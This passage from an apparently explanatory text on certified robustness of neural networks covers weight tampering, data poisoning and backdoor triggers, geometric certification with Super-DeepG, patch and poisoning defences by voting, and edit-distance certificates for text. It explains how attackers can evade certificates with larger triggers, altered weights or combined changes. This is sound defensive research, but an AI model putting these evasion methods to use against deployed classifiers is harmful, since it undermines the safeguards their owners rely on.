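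The agreement is suggestive, but the three people were members of the research team. The attack also targeted the network rather than human vision, so a different attack might have fooled people more often. The results cannot be compared with L2 certificates, because the L∞ limit allows changes with an L2 length up to 12 times 36/255. For L2, Bartoldson and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Gaziv and colleagues in which small changes to ImageNet pictures fooled people, more easily when the attack targeted a robust network.

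### Changes to the network itself

A certificate is a proof about one function, so it does not cover an attacker who changes the network instead of the input. The simplest such attack is to change a stored weight after the owner has computed the certificates. In the running example, flipping the sign bit of the hidden unit's output weight turns the function into x2 − ReLU(x1 − x2). At (0.8, −0.5), this lowers the score from 0.8 to −1.8 and changes the class. The owner can prevent this by checking a cryptographic fingerprint of the weights before each use, or by computing certificates from the weights in memory.

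An attacker who poisons the training data changes the network before it is certified. Certification may then prove that the poisoned network's answers are stable, including the ones the attacker wanted.

If an input has a sound certified radius of R, no backdoor trigger with an L2 size below R can change its label, however the network was trained. An attacker can get around this by using a larger trigger, and a patch of a few pixels is usually enough because its L2 size is well above the radii that certifiers reach on colour photographs.

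### Certificates for other sets

A certifier can prove that the class is constant on any precisely described set S(x) of altered inputs, not only on an L2 ball. Brau and colleagues, for example, define robustness for any measure of distance. A narrow set can allow a stronger guarantee. At (0.8, −0.5) in the running example, the true L2 radius of 0.8 guarantees that lowering both coordinates by the same amount is safe up to 0.566 each. A certificate for only these equal decreases would reach 0.8 each, which is a change of L2 size 1.131.

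For rotations, shifts, scaling and shearing, Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues (2026), in *Certified geometric robustness*, present a certifier named Super-DeepG. As a picture rotates, each pixel's value follows a curve that depends on the angle. The certifier encloses every curve between two straight lines:

1. It computes the pixel's value at a few angles and fits one line just below these values and another just above them.
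2. It computes an upper bound L on how fast the gap between curve and line can change.
3. It divides the range of angles, of width w, into N equal parts and measures the gap in the middle of each. Elsewhere the gap can be smaller by at most Lw/(2N), so the certifier moves the lines outwards far enough to allow for that.

The lines then limit the input, and CROWN bounds the scores as it does for an ordinary ball. To keep the bounds tight, the certifier splits a wide range of angles into short intervals and certifies an image only if every interval passes. On MNIST, with rotations of up to 30 degrees, it certified 86 per cent of images using 6-degree intervals and 98 per cent using 1-degree intervals.

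The table gives the main results, in per cent. Some of the networks had special training to make geometric certification easier.

| Data and change | Special training | Test images | Ordinary accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, rotation up to 30° | no | 100 | 98 | 98 |
| MNIST, shift up to 1 pixel each way | no | 100 | 99 | 98 |
| CIFAR-10, rotation up to 10° | no | 100 | 74 | 65 |
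| CIFAR-10, rotation up to 10° | yes | 10,000 | 80.5 | 63.1 |
| Tiny ImageNet, rotation up to 5° | no | 100 | – | 18 |
| Tiny ImageNet, rotation up to 5° | yes | 10,000 | 26.0 | 13.0 |

Super-DeepG also certified 69 of 100 CIFAR-10 images against small shears, and the network classified 72 of the 100 correctly. Results from 100 images can be off by several points. On MNIST, tighter bounds could add almost no certified accuracy. For rotations on CIFAR-10, certified accuracy is 9 points below ordinary accuracy in one row and 17 in the other, and loose bounds may explain part of each gap. Tiny ImageNet is far harder. In the two rows with special training, Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues chose the interval length to match a rival certifier's result, so shorter intervals might certify more images.

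Much of the recent progress is in speed. An older certifier, DeepG, reached the same 65 per cent on CIFAR-10 but took 2,390 seconds per image, compared with 7.6 for Super-DeepG. Part of this difference comes from hardware, because Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues ran DeepG on a CPU and their own method on a GPU.

These certificates hold only for images produced with one interpolation formula and one way of filling the empty corners after a rotation. In the camera-movement experiments, filling the borders with copies of the image content gave better certified results than filling them with black. A real camera that turns by 10 degrees records new scenery at the edges and does not interpolate the image.

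A certifier can use voting to prove robustness against patches. Suppose a classifier divides a CIFAR-10 picture into overlapping vertical strips four pixels wide, one starting at each of the 32 columns and wrapping around at the edge. It labels each strip separately, and each label counts as one vote. A 5 × 5 patch touches at most eight strips, wherever the attacker puts it and whatever it contains. Changing eight votes can reduce the winner's lead by at most 16, so a lead of 17 or more proves that no such patch can change the result. This method lowers accuracy because each vote depends on only an eighth of the picture. A larger patch, or two patches in different places, may touch more strips than the proof allows for.

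The same argument applies to poisoned training data. The owner divides the training images into separate parts by a fixed rule that depends only on each image, trains one network on each part and lets the networks vote. Adding or removing one image then affects only one network. If 250 networks share the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10 and the winning class leads by 80 votes, the answer is safe against 39 added images. Lorenz and colleagues poisoned their networks with images amounting to 1 per cent of the data, which would be 500 images here. Guaranteeing an answer against 500 added images would take more than 1,000 networks, each trained on fewer than 50 images. The guarantee also applies only to unaltered test inputs.

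Text also needs a different measure, because inserting one letter moves every later letter along by one position, much as a shift moves every pixel in an image. The Levenshtein distance is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one text into another, so it counts the inserted letter as a single edit. Brau and colleagues describe a 2025 method by Abad Rocamora and colleagues that bounds each layer's Lipschitz constant with respect to an extension of this distance. The method can then certify robustness to a number of edits in one pass through the network. A ball defined by edit distance still has both errors of the L2 ball. It may leave out a paraphrase that keeps the meaning but needs dozens of edits, and it may include a text whose meaning changes because one edit turns "now" into "not".

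Certificates for several kinds of change do not protect against a combination of those changes. At (0.8, 0.8) in the running example, the class stays the same under any change to one coordinate and under any L2 change smaller than 1.131. An attacker who can make both kinds of change can change the class by setting the first coordinate to −5 and then lowering the second by 0.8, although a certificate covers each step on its own.
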